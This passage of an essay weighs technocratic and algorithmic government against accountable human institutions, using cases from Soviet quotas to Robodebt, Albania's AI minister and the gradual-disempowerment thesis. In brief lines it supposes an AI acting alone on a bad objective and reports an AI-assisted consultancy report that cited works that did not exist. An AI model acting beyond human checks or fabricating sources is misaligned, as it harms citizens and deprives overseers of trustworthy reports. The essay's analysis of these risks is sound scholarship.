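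Even Goodkind's highest estimate doesn't show that preventing those births was good. South Korea and Taiwan reached very low fertility without a one-child limit. China let all couples have two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births still fell, and the population has shrunk since 2022. Unlike a missile's course, which can be corrected in either direction, births are much easier for a state to prevent than to bring about.

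More computing power wouldn't have corrected any of this, and the computing power Song had may have done harm. He could use computers that other population experts lacked, which helped him dominate the debate.

### Rice, pests and water in Bali

On Bali, the planners made the mistake of removing a system whose purpose they didn't understand. Rice farmers there belong to associations called subaks, which share water from rivers and tunnels. For centuries, a network of water temples had coordinated when each subak planted and when it left its fields empty.

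In the early 1970s Indonesia needed more rice for its growing population, so the provincial government told Balinese farmers to drop the temples' schedule and plant new fast-growing varieties as often as they could. District offices soon reported "chaos in the water-scheduling system" and "explosions of pest populations", according to a 1994 newspaper report reprinted in IWMI's *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*.

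The planners had tried to maximise the number of harvests and had overlooked a trade-off. If all the subaks plant together, their fields are also empty together, so pests starve, but everyone needs water in the same weeks. If the subaks take turns, the water goes further, but pests can always move to another field. An invented example has eight subaks on a river that can flood the fields of only four at once:

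| Planting schedule | Subaks with enough water | Crop lost to pests | Harvest (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 4 | 5% | 48% |
| Two blocks of four neighbours | 8 | 10% | 90% |
| Each on its own schedule | 8 | 50% | 50% |

The temples' solution resembled the middle row. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing learned about it from farmers who were worried about their crops. He tried to explain it to the Asian Development Bank, which was funding a large irrigation project, but the bank paid little attention. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer then built a computer model of 172 subaks on two rivers and compared seven ways of coordinating them, from one schedule for all to a separate schedule for each. The temples' arrangement produced the best harvests with either the old rice or the new, and the bank later admitted its mistake.

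This popular example of local wisdom defeating experts needs two qualifications. Pests also devastated rice in parts of Indonesia that had no water temples, partly because insecticides killed the pests' natural enemies. And the planners were right about the new rice varieties, which helped the country grow enough rice for itself by 1984.

Lansing and Kremer also used their model to argue that subaks could have formed such a network without a central designer, each by following simple local rules. Janssen (2007), in *Coordination in irrigation systems*, tested this and found that the result depended on assumptions about how pests behave and how farmers make decisions. For example, if pests barely spread between fields, neighbours have little reason to plant together. So the model is good evidence that coordination was valuable, but weaker evidence that it will emerge by itself.

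Better computation helped in Bali only after someone had asked the farmers what the temples were for. In 1970, a more powerful model that left out pests would have made the case for continuous planting look even stronger.

### Fire stations in New York

New York City made a milder version of the same mistake under a democratic government. In 1969 the city and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation best known for its military work, set up an institute to improve city services. The fire department faced a steep rise in fires and pressure to save money, and RAND's analysts built models of where to put its engines.

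They didn't have good data on how much damage a delay caused, so they used response times and distances. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum found that the average distance an engine travels is roughly

*D* = *k*√(*A*/*n*)

where *A* is the area, *n* is the number of engines free to respond, and *k* depends on the street layout. Suppose two districts of equal size have four engines each. In a quiet district all four are usually free, so closing one station raises the average distance by 15 per cent. In a busy district two are usually out at other fires. Closing a station there leaves one free engine instead of two, which raises the distance by 41 per cent.

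The formula handles this difference correctly if *n* counts only free engines. But the journalist Joe Flood reports in *The Fires* (2010) that a model the city used to choose stations for closure assumed engines were always available. This made the busiest districts, which had many stations close together, look well protected. In 1972 the city closed six fire companies and moved seven others, and it made further cuts during its financial crisis. Many of the companies lost were in poor neighbourhoods, including the South Bronx, where fires were already common.

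It is hard to say how much the closures contributed, because nobody has cleanly separated their effect from those of arson and poverty. Fires had been rising since the 1960s, and landlords were abandoning buildings or having them burned for the insurance. The public health researchers Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argued, plausibly, that the cuts let fires spread from one building to the next and drove residents out.

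Residents could object, but some had more success than others. Flood describes officials sparing stations in politically influential areas. In 1975 people in one Brooklyn neighbourhood occupied their closed fire station for more than a year, until the city agreed to restore its engine.

Better computation would have helped more here than in any of the other failures. RAND already had a simulation that tracked busy engines, and a modern fire department records every journey. An accurate model would have made the danger to the Bronx hard to miss, although the city would still have had to decide which neighbourhoods should bear the cuts.

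### Eradicating smallpox

Technocrats also achieved the eradication of smallpox, one of the greatest successes in the history of government. When the World Health Organization began its intensified campaign in 1967, the disease was infecting more than 10 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

The first plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of people in every affected country. The reason for 80 per cent was that, if each patient would infect five others in a population without immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/5 of people are immune. But a national average of 80 per cent can include villages where hardly anyone is immune, and some well-vaccinated regions still had outbreaks.

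In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, didn't have enough smallpox vaccine for everybody. He and his colleagues found the cases, vaccinated the people around them, and stopped the outbreak, although much of the population remained unprotected. The campaign then adopted this method widely. Its planners had been using the number of vaccinations as their target, and they replaced it with the number of cases found and contained, which was much closer to what they wanted.

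The campaign's workers also looked hard for their own failures. Teams searched from house to house and offered rewards to anyone who reported a case. International commissions then checked each country's claim to be free of the disease. However, some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. It had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination protected people for years. The same organisation's campaign against malaria, which began in 1955, relied heavily on a standard programme of spraying insecticide. Mosquitoes developed resistance, and the campaign ended in 1969 without eradicating the disease. Good planners can fail at a harder problem, especially if they can't change their method. Paper records were enough for finding smallpox cases, though better computers might have sped up the search.

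### Housing Singapore

When Singapore's Housing and Development Board started work in 1960, about 9 per cent of the population lived in public housing, and many families lived in crowded shophouses or wooden settlements without proper sanitation. The board built more than 50,000 flats in its first five years. Today nearly 80 per cent of residents live in its flats, and most of those households own them on long leases.

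The board first tried to build as many basic homes as it could, quickly and cheaply. This goal didn't take into account the villages the board cleared or the wishes of many people who lived in them. A 1966 law let the state take land for less than its market value, and owners could do little about it.

People had some ways to show the board it was wrong. They could see whether a flat had water and a roof, and decline to buy it. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, thousands of new flats stood unsold. The board responded with a system under which it starts building only after buyers have booked most of the flats in a project. That system later reacted too slowly to rising demand. Housing costs became an issue in the 2011 election, in which the ruling party received its lowest share of the vote since independence. The government then began building much faster.

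These checks were real but limited. One party has governed throughout, and in the 1990s it gave districts that voted for it priority when renovating estates. Singapore is also a small, rich city whose government owns most of the land, so a larger country might not be able to copy it. Better forecasts could have reduced the surplus and the later shortage, but the booking system gave the board evidence of what particular families would buy, which a forecast alone doesn't provide.

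### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James Scott studied failed schemes, including Soviet collective farms and forced villages in Tanzania, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that the worst disasters combine four things:

- The state simplifies nature and society so that officials can record and rearrange them.
- Planners have a "high-modernist" faith that science can redesign social life.
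- An authoritarian government is willing to use force to carry out the design.
- Civil society is too weak to resist.

Rough judgements about the cases look like this:

| | Simplification | High-modernist faith | Authoritarian force | Weak civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet quotas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-child policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bali | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
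| New York | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Cybersyn | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Smallpox | Yes | Partly | In places | In places |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The two schemes that meet every condition did the most harm, as Scott would predict. Bali also fits his account fairly well, because the temples survived and farmers could go back to them. But the simplification condition hardly separates the failures from the successes, since a smallpox team has to list households and a housing board has to count families. An algorithm that governs people will nearly always meet this condition because it needs data about their circumstances, so meeting it isn't much of a warning by itself.

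A scheme can succeed even when all four of Scott's conditions are present. China eliminated smallpox by the early 1960s with mass vaccination under Mao, when all four were. Scott chose his cases because they failed, so his book can't show how often similar schemes succeed. He does explain that bad schemes grow so large because nobody can stop them.

The successful planners, the smallpox teams and the housing board, also pursued goals that most people shared, measured results that people could see for themselves, and changed their methods when those results were bad. Soviet planners often had a reasonable goal too, but they rewarded people for reporting that they had reached it.

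### Are failures just easier to remember?

Defenders of technocracy can object that historians write about disasters and ignore successes, such as working drains. This could greatly distort the record. Suppose 80 of 100 government schemes succeed, and historians write about nine-tenths of the failures but only one-tenth of the successes. Readers would learn of 18 failures and 8 successes, and might conclude that about 70 per cent of schemes fail, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

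The objection is right that a handful of cases, whether successes or failures, can't show how often planning works. Engineers who chlorinated city water and health officials who added iodine to salt prevented an enormous amount of illness, and few people know their names.

Cases are more useful for showing how schemes go wrong. The Chelyabinsk case alone shows that officials who earn bonuses for finished flats may accept flats without roofs. A high success rate does not settle whether to take a particular risk, because one rare disaster can cancel out many smaller gains, as in the ambulance example. Planners who work on a small scale first, as Popper recommended, can keep most of the gains and avoid the largest losses.

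### What more data and computing would have changed

Past planners also lacked today's data and computing, so their failures may be a poor guide to what AI could do. This is a good objection where planners couldn't get the information they wanted. New York could now track every fire engine, and with today's technology a Soviet minister could have checked reports of new flats against satellite photographs.

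AI might also detect things that planners forgot to ask about. Within a season or two, a system that read Bali's district reports could have connected the spread of pests to the new planting orders. Another could have read all 10,000 petitions that reached the Soviet control commission each year and combined the warnings about meat. Past planners had nothing comparable, and this ability may be a bigger improvement than faster calculation.

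But somebody still has to act on what the system finds. The Soviet commission had warnings and neglected them, the development bank paid little attention to Lansing, and China's leaders knew that Liang had proposed a gentler policy. An AI with the authority to act alone might respond sooner, but if a government gave it a bad objective, such as cutting the population to 700 million by 2080, greater competence would make it more dangerous.

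Around 1980, a Chinese demographer who doubted Song's projections had few ways to run rival ones, while today a student could do it on a laptop in an afternoon. Wider access to computing therefore helps critics as well as planners, but critics would lose much of that advantage if a government relied on a system far stronger than any they could use.

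## What accountability does for results

Soviet and Chinese leaders could ignore warnings about their plans because nobody had the power to make them change course. Many people see that power as part of what makes a government legitimate, whatever its results. It may also lead to better decisions. If it does, a government that replaces accountable officials with a cleverer system could make worse decisions, which should worry even people who care only about outcomes.

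Suppose a faulty gauge leads the valley's water software to cut off a row of orchards. The growers notice within days, and if they can complain to someone who has to answer them, the authority learns of an error that its instruments did not detect. Board members who want to keep their seats have a reason to repair the gauge, even if they don't care about the growers. If they leave it broken, voters can peacefully replace them with people who have no mistake of their own to hide.

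A defender of deference could reply that software needs only the growers' information, not an incentive to admit mistakes, because it doesn't stand for re-election. But people with careers to protect still choose its objective, buy it, and decide whether to pass complaints on to it. The power to remove a ruler also matters when the ruler means well but can't see an error, which could happen with an AI system as well as a person.

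### Famine and democracy

The best-known evidence that accountability saves lives comes from the economist Amartya Sen. He wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

Sen thinks famines are easy to prevent if a government tries. The victims are mostly poor people who have lost their incomes, so a government can hire them for public works to let them buy food. Elections and newspapers give it strong reasons to try. India had famines under British rule until 1943, but Sen argues that they stopped once it had a multiparty democracy. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961. The policies responsible continued for three years, with no opposition party or free newspaper to attack them. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes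 Mao Zedong as saying afterwards that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

The votes of those at risk can't fully explain this, because a famine typically threatens less than 10 per cent of the population. On OUPblog, Sen describes democracy as decision-making through open public reasoning, which suggests that newspapers and opposition parties also help by persuading the rest of the population to care about them.

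Famines have still occurred in countries with competitive elections or a free press. One survey found that during a drought in the Indian state of Bihar, food intake in several regions fell from 2,200 calories a day in 1966 to nearly 1,200 in 1967. Registered deaths in 1967 were 34 per cent above their 1968 level. Myhrvold-Hanssen counts this as a famine in a democracy with a free press. He also cites the severe famine in southern Sudan in 1986–89, when the country had competitive elections. Southerners had too few seats in the assembly, and the press largely ignored them. Malawi had a free press when famine struck in 2002. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin 2008) mainly blames the government's worsening relations with foreign donors.

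The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* compares famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression. Except in southern Sudan, each famine in the freer countries it examines killed fewer than 100,000 people. Several of these famines struck minorities with little political influence, which some scholars say explains the slow response in Bihar.

World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* counts 22 African famines since independence, 21 under autocracies and one in an electoral democracy, Nigeria in 2016. It finds none in liberal democracies, which combine competitive elections with the rule of law, but Africa has had few of them. Twenty-two famines in about 2,500 country-years is one per 114 country-years. At that rate, if liberal democracies accounted for only 100 country-years, they would have had a 41 per cent chance of avoiding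 famine by luck. Seventeen of the famines happened during conflicts, and war can destroy harvests and democratic institutions.

Sen's claim could also become true by definition, if people stopped calling a country democratic once it had a famine. The blog post *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Zimbabwe was a democracy in the sense that mattered for Sen's theory, because Robert Mugabe couldn't keep ruling against the people's wishes. Three years later Mugabe lost the first round of an election but stayed in power after his supporters attacked the opposition.

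The evidence supports the claim that famines are rarer and smaller where people can publish bad news and remove their government, but the claim that democracies never have famines is too strong. The protection is weakest for groups whose votes and complaints count for little.

### Newspapers and relief in India

Comparing states within one democracy avoids some of these problems. Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, studied 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They start with a model in which some politicians always help people in need, some never do, and the rest help only if it improves their chance of re-election. For this last group, what matters is how much that chance rises as more vulnerable people learn that the politician has helped:

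rise in chance of winning = *γσ* / ((1 − *γ*) × *r*) × rise in share informed

Here *γ* is the vulnerable share of the population, *σ* is their turnout, and *r* is the width of the range of the politician's possible support among everyone else. If 40 per cent of people are vulnerable, 60 per cent of them vote, and the range is 40 points wide, the fraction equals 1. Informing another 1 per cent of vulnerable people then adds one percentage point to the politician's chance of winning. Halving their turnout would halve this gain, and a politician who is certain to win or lose has no reason to help.

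The data fit the model fairly well. When food production fell by 10 per cent, states with typical newspaper circulation distributed 1 per cent more public food, while those at the 75th percentile of circulation distributed 2.28 per cent more. Governments also responded more strongly where turnout was higher and elections were closer. Richer states were no more responsive than poorer ones.

Besley and Burgess found that newspapers in local languages accounted for the result, while those in English and Hindi made no clear difference. Local papers are more likely to report a flooded district and to have readers who live there. States with many newspaper readers could also differ in other ways, such as literacy, but general literacy would not easily explain the difference between local-language papers and the others.

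The same incentives can distort policy. The states distributed about 15 per cent more food in election and pre-election years, although hunger doesn't rise and fall with elections. In the United States, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparing for disasters. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. An AI system that ignored elections might do better, if its objective included reducing future damage.

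### Democracy and growth

Famine relief is an easy case, because everyone wants it to work and can see when it fails. It is harder to tell whether accountability makes countries richer. In 1999, Sen thought there was probably no clear relation between democracy and growth.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years, compared with remaining a nondemocracy, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The estimate is based on data from 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, including 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it.

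The main difficulty is that countries often become democratic after a slump, so a careless comparison could mistake the recovery or the damage for an effect of democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues used two different statistical methods to compare countries with similar recent economic histories. Their third approach used regional waves of democratisation, such as several neighbours replacing dictators within a few years, because these can push a country towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economy. All three approaches gave estimates of roughly 20 to 25 per cent.

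This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but neighbours' politics can also affect a country's economy in ways that are hard to rule out. Earlier studies disagreed, and *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) calls the wider literature's results weak at best. The study's measure of democracy also combines elections, limits on the executive and some civil rights, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from accountability. Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies end favours to rulers' cronies, which is one possible source of the gain.

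### Where autocrats and unelected officials do well

An average gain of 20 per cent is small compared with the growth of some autocracies. Income per person in China has risen more than tenfold since 1978, and Singapore and South Korea also grew very fast under authoritarian governments. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, argued that such governments were better at development. Sen replies that Lee's argument relies on selected cases, since democratic Botswana also had one of the world's best growth records. He adds that the policies behind East Asia's success, such as schooling and land reform, didn't require repression.

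But Sen's own work contains a stronger point in favour of some autocracies. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze calculated that about 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year if India had matched China's lower death rate. Over eight years, that adds up to more deaths than China's famine caused. India's newspapers and elections were good at preventing sudden mass starvation but much worse at reducing ordinary malnutrition, which rarely makes news. A ruler that cared equally about every death, reported or not, could therefore improve on a democracy.

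Finding such a ruler and keeping it that way is difficult. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, and found that economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, for better or worse, but not clearly after the deaths of democratic leaders. The choice of ruler therefore matters more in an autocracy. Supporters of deference can answer that people could test an AI system before appointing it, which nobody could do with Mao. But a system that passed its tests might do badly in conditions the tests didn't cover, as GeoMatch did at first during the pandemic.

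Independent central banks are the usual example of democracies getting better results by limiting voters' direct control, and appointed city treasurers are another. Alexander Whalley estimated that appointing a city treasurer in California, instead of electing one, cut the city's borrowing costs by 13 to 23 per cent. Few voters can judge a treasurer's skill. But appointed treasurers still answer to elected officials, so this is evidence for indirect accountability, not for removing accountability altogether.

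### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm simple software can do when people can't get its decisions corrected. It started with pilots in 2015, and from 2016 it automatically compared the incomes welfare recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office had only a yearly total, so the scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

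Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half:

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but averaging made it look as though she had hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (a rule invented for this example), the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all, even though she owed nothing. According to The Conversation, averaging made little sense for people without regular full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

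Under the older system, computers flagged about 300,000 mismatches a year and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of them. Robodebt could send 20,000 notices a week because officials no longer had to establish that a debt existed. Recipients instead had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips older than the tax office asks people to keep. If they didn't respond, the government could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds.

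The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

Officials had plenty of warning. Lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful, and from 2017 an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against it. According to The Canberra Times, the department neither followed these rulings nor appealed against them, which spared it bad publicity because an appeal would have made the cases public. The manager of the appeals branch told the later inquiry that she had not read a key ruling, because 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily (2023)). That is about 33 decisions per person. An ombudsman and a Senate committee also investigated in 2017, but the scheme continued.

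Robodebt ended because a recipient took the government to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that averaging was unlawful. Voters had re-elected that government six months earlier, so elections didn't stop it. But they helped reveal what had happened, since the opposition promised a royal commission and set one up after winning in 2022. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people, including former prime minister Scott Morrison.

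Robodebt failed even as a way to save money, and listening to the tribunal in 2017 would have cost the government much less. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million to collect A$785 million, a gain of A$179 million. It had first forecast that it would recover A$1.5 billion. It then had to repay the money. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, and the total cost has passed A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

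### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the rule for repaying childcare benefits was a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves and claim the rest as a benefit. If a family couldn't document its full contribution, the tax authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 could owe all of it because a few hundred euros were undocumented. Officials wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some lost their homes.

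From 2013, the authority used software to select risky applications for review, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff who received a high-risk case didn't learn why the software had chosen it.

Accountability failed at a different point in the Netherlands than in Australia. Robodebt's tribunal ruled correctly and the department ignored it, but the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until 2019. Parents were heard mainly because of a persistent lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, yet the prime minister's party won the election two months later and he stayed in office. Removing rulers peacefully is an imprecise remedy when a scandal harms a small minority and voters have other concerns.

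### What more capable software would have changed

Neither scheme needed advanced AI. Robodebt's central error was dividing by 26, and The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* notes that even an early version of ChatGPT could spot the flaw. A better system could also have read all 13,000 tribunal decisions and shown the department that it kept losing for the same reason.

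Government lawyers had said that averaging was unlawful, but officials continued because they wanted the savings. An AI system might refuse to issue unlawful notices, but the outcome would then depend on whether ministers could replace it with one that would issue them.

More capable software could have made the Dutch scandal worse. Suppose 50,000 families have small gaps in their paperwork, and a rule takes back the whole benefit from every family found to have one. Software that finds a fifth of these families would ruin 10,000 of them, while software that finds nine-tenths would ruin 45,000 without making any factual mistakes. Someone would still have to question the rule, or the system would need permission to do so.

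After Robodebt, Australia repeated part of the problem with an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the process didn't change to match. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that 964 people had unlawfully lost their payments between April 2022 and July 2024. The error affected far fewer people than Robodebt, and the Ombudsman caught it, but only after more than two years.

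The consulting firm Deloitte had meanwhile reviewed the same penalty system for the government. An academic noticed that its report cited works that didn't exist. Deloitte had used AI to help write the report, and it refunded A$98,000. A government that uses AI to check its automated decisions still needs somebody to check the AI's work.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has tried to use AI to make officials more honest. Its government launched an assistant called Diella in January 2025 to help people use public services online. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister and promised that it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. The promise was appealing because Albania is under pressure to reduce corruption and hopes to join the European Union by 2030.

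Three months later, prosecutors put the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that investigators suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. Prosecutors have examined 19 procurements worth up to about €59 million, and allege that members of the group threatened competitors and inflated prices (Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026)). By August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

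The case therefore doesn't show that Diella is corrupt or that the idea can't work. Software that compares every bid with past prices could find inflated contracts that a busy official would miss. But it could miss the kind of intimidation alleged in this case. Suppose three firms could do a job for €8 million, €9 million and €10 million, and criminals frighten the two cheaper firms into withdrawing. Software that checks the remaining bid may find nothing wrong with it. Kidnappers allegedly threatened to kill one entrepreneur unless he dropped his appeals against AKSHI tenders. He needed police protection and a prosecutor willing to investigate powerful people.

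Rama has said that Diella will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and the government has said that people will be able to audit its decisions. As of August 2026, though, the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. So far, human prosecutors who are independent of AKSHI have been the main check on corruption at the agency.

### Work, taxes and consent

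Courts, newspapers and elections can correct a government only if it has some reason to respond to them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this reason may weaken as AI replaces people, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. States serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in armies, and because a government that loses their consent may face strikes or a revolt. If AI does most of this work, a government risks much less by neglecting its citizens.

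Suppose taxes on wages provide 60 per cent of a government's revenue. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 30 per cent of its income for as long as the strike lasted. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and wages provide only 4 per cent, the same strike would cost 2 per cent. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, as some did in past revolutions, but automated weapons might fire when ordered.

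Each step could look sensible. A ministry automates its offices to save money, and a company does so to keep up with competitors. As companies need fewer workers, they may also speed up the process by lobbying for laws that suit AI-run businesses. People could keep their votes throughout, but those votes could have less and less effect.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could slow that progress and give people time to respond. This is a fair objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but AI progress has sped up during 2026, so relying on an interruption would be unwise.

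Another objection is that governments already serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners often do well in democracies because they vote, and children because adults care about them. But pensioners and children live among workers who want them treated well, and most workers expect to grow old. It is less clear what would happen if governments needed hardly anyone's work.

Countries that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing workers. Many are autocracies, and the political scientist Michael Ross has argued that oil makes democracy less likely. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute this because they found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, but it already had strong courts, parties and unions. This suggests that democracy can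 survive the loss of people's economic leverage if they have already secured their rights.

People could also ask AI advisers to warn them about the loss of influence and help them organise against it. This might work well if citizens control the advisers and the government still has to respond. In the valley, a grain farmer's assistant could tell her exactly how the authority had treated her unfairly. But if the authority earned its money by selling electricity from the dam, ran the gates without staff and had stopped holding elections, nobody would need to listen to her complaint, however good it was.

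## Is attachment to human institutions nostalgia?

Many people would want to keep an elected water board even if software shared out the water better. They can give reasons, such as being able to vote the board out, but they may find these reasons convincing only because they grew up with boards and parliaments. Supporters of deference can turn this suspicion into an argument:

1. People prefer human institutions mainly because those institutions are familiar.
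2. Familiarity is no evidence that an institution is good.
3. So the preference should carry no weight in deciding who rules.

Dismissing attachment to human institutions as nostalgia is what philosophers call a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by explaining where it came from. But a belief can be correct whatever led someone to hold it, so the argument can't show by itself that software should govern.

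Critics of human institutions use "nostalgia" and "status quo bias" almost interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. In *The Future of Nostalgia* (2001), the literary scholar Svetlana Boym distinguished restorative nostalgia, the wish to rebuild a lost home, from reflective nostalgia, in which a person dwells on the loss but leaves room for doubt. A retired farmer who campaigns to bring back the water board exactly as it was in 1975 shows restorative nostalgia. If his neighbour misses the old meetings but remembers that the board never listened to women, her nostalgia is reflective.

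Nostalgia is for things that are gone, and people still run most public institutions, so for now the more relevant charge is status quo bias, which means preferring an arrangement only because it is already in place. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how they would invest an inheritance. Some chose among several options on equal terms. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the options and that moving it would cost almost nothing. An option was much more popular when it was presented as the existing investment.

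A study of Californian electricity customers found something similar. Among people with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one. Some customers may have adapted sensibly to what they had, for example by buying a generator, but this probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

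### More algorithms, fewer, or the same

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias. They were writing about raising human intelligence, but the method applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that both an increase and a decrease would make things worse has to explain why the present level is better than those just above and below it. Few levels can be, so a society would need some luck to have landed on one.

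If algorithms make 20 per cent of a country's public decisions, anyone who opposes both a cut to 15 per cent and a rise to 25 has to explain why 20 is better. The figure probably came from old budgets, software contracts and the order in which offices bought computers.

Many critics of algorithmic governance pass this test easily. Someone who wants to abolish automated welfare penalties thinks the present share is too high, so status quo bias can't explain her view. Another critic might want more software in flood control and less in benefits offices. The total could stay at 20 per cent even though she wants large changes, so the test works better on one task at a time than on the overall share.

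Bostrom and Ord accept some reasons for keeping things as they are, such as the cost of changing, which may be why the United States hasn't fully adopted the metric system. If automating another 5 per cent of decisions would save $2 million a year but cost $15 million to set up, the change pays off over ten years but not over five. Removing existing software also costs money, so it can be sensible to keep 20 per cent of decisions automated even if 23 per cent would have been a better starting point. But Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily exaggerate these one-time costs, while the benefits of changing can be permanent.

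Risk is another possible reason. An uncertain change can turn out better than expected as well as worse, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo. It does if the possible losses are larger than the possible gains, and especially if nobody can undo them. Suppose new software has a 70 per cent chance of gaining the valley $10 million a year and a 30 per cent chance of making a loss, and a year's use would reveal which. Over 20 years, the expected results are:

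| | If the loss is $10 million a year | If the loss is $30 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | $0 | $0 |
| Adopt permanently | $80 million | −$40 million |
| Adopt, with the power to stop after a year | $137 million | $131 million |

The danger of an irreversible mistake here is a good reason to protect the power to stop, but it doesn't do much to justify refusing a trial. Refusing is easier to justify if people would lose that power during the trial, perhaps because the engineers forgot how to run the gates. Automation is often easier to add than to remove, so someone can reasonably demand more evidence for increasing it than for reducing it, even if they don't think the current level is ideal.

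The test covers only consequences, so it doesn't directly address objections about domination or an equal say. But people who make those objections can test themselves in a similar way. For example, those who oppose algorithms because citizens would lose control can ask whether they also want citizens to gain more control over lobbyists and regulators. If they are content with how little control citizens have over them now, they may well have a status quo bias.

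### Would anyone switch it off again?

In their second method, the double reversal test, Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe, permanent therapy can offset the damage, so people use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were originally. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. And if it is good to end up cleverer that way, it would also have been good to use the therapy without any poison.

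In a similar story about government, a hardware fault disables old systems and cuts the algorithms' share of decisions from 20 to 15 per cent. The government automates some other tasks to get back to 20. Two years later engineers fix the fault, and the share will rise to 25 unless someone switches something off. If nobody wants to switch anything off, that suggests the country should have moved to 25 per cent in the first place.

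The inference is weaker here than in the poison case. Bostrom and Ord stipulate that the therapy is safe, but the government had to use its new software for two years to learn whether it worked. The government has also already paid for the software. If it cost $15 million and now saves $1 million a year, keeping it makes sense, but the savings alone would take 15 years to cover the purchase price.

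Suppose instead that a staff shortage pushes the share up to 25 per cent, so the government trains more people to bring it back to 20. When the shortage ends, the share drops to 15. If nobody then wants to automate more tasks to get back to 20, that is a reason to think 15 was better all along. The double reversal test can therefore favour people or software, depending on which does the job better.

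### Work that nobody sees

The debunking argument also assumes that an institution's age tells us nothing about its merit. *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, an extract from the politician Edmund Burke's 1790 attack on the French Revolution, gives a reason to doubt this. Burke thought a state's prosperity might depend on "obscure and almost latent causes" that look unimportant at first, so people should use "infinite caution" before pulling down an institution that has worked tolerably well for ages.

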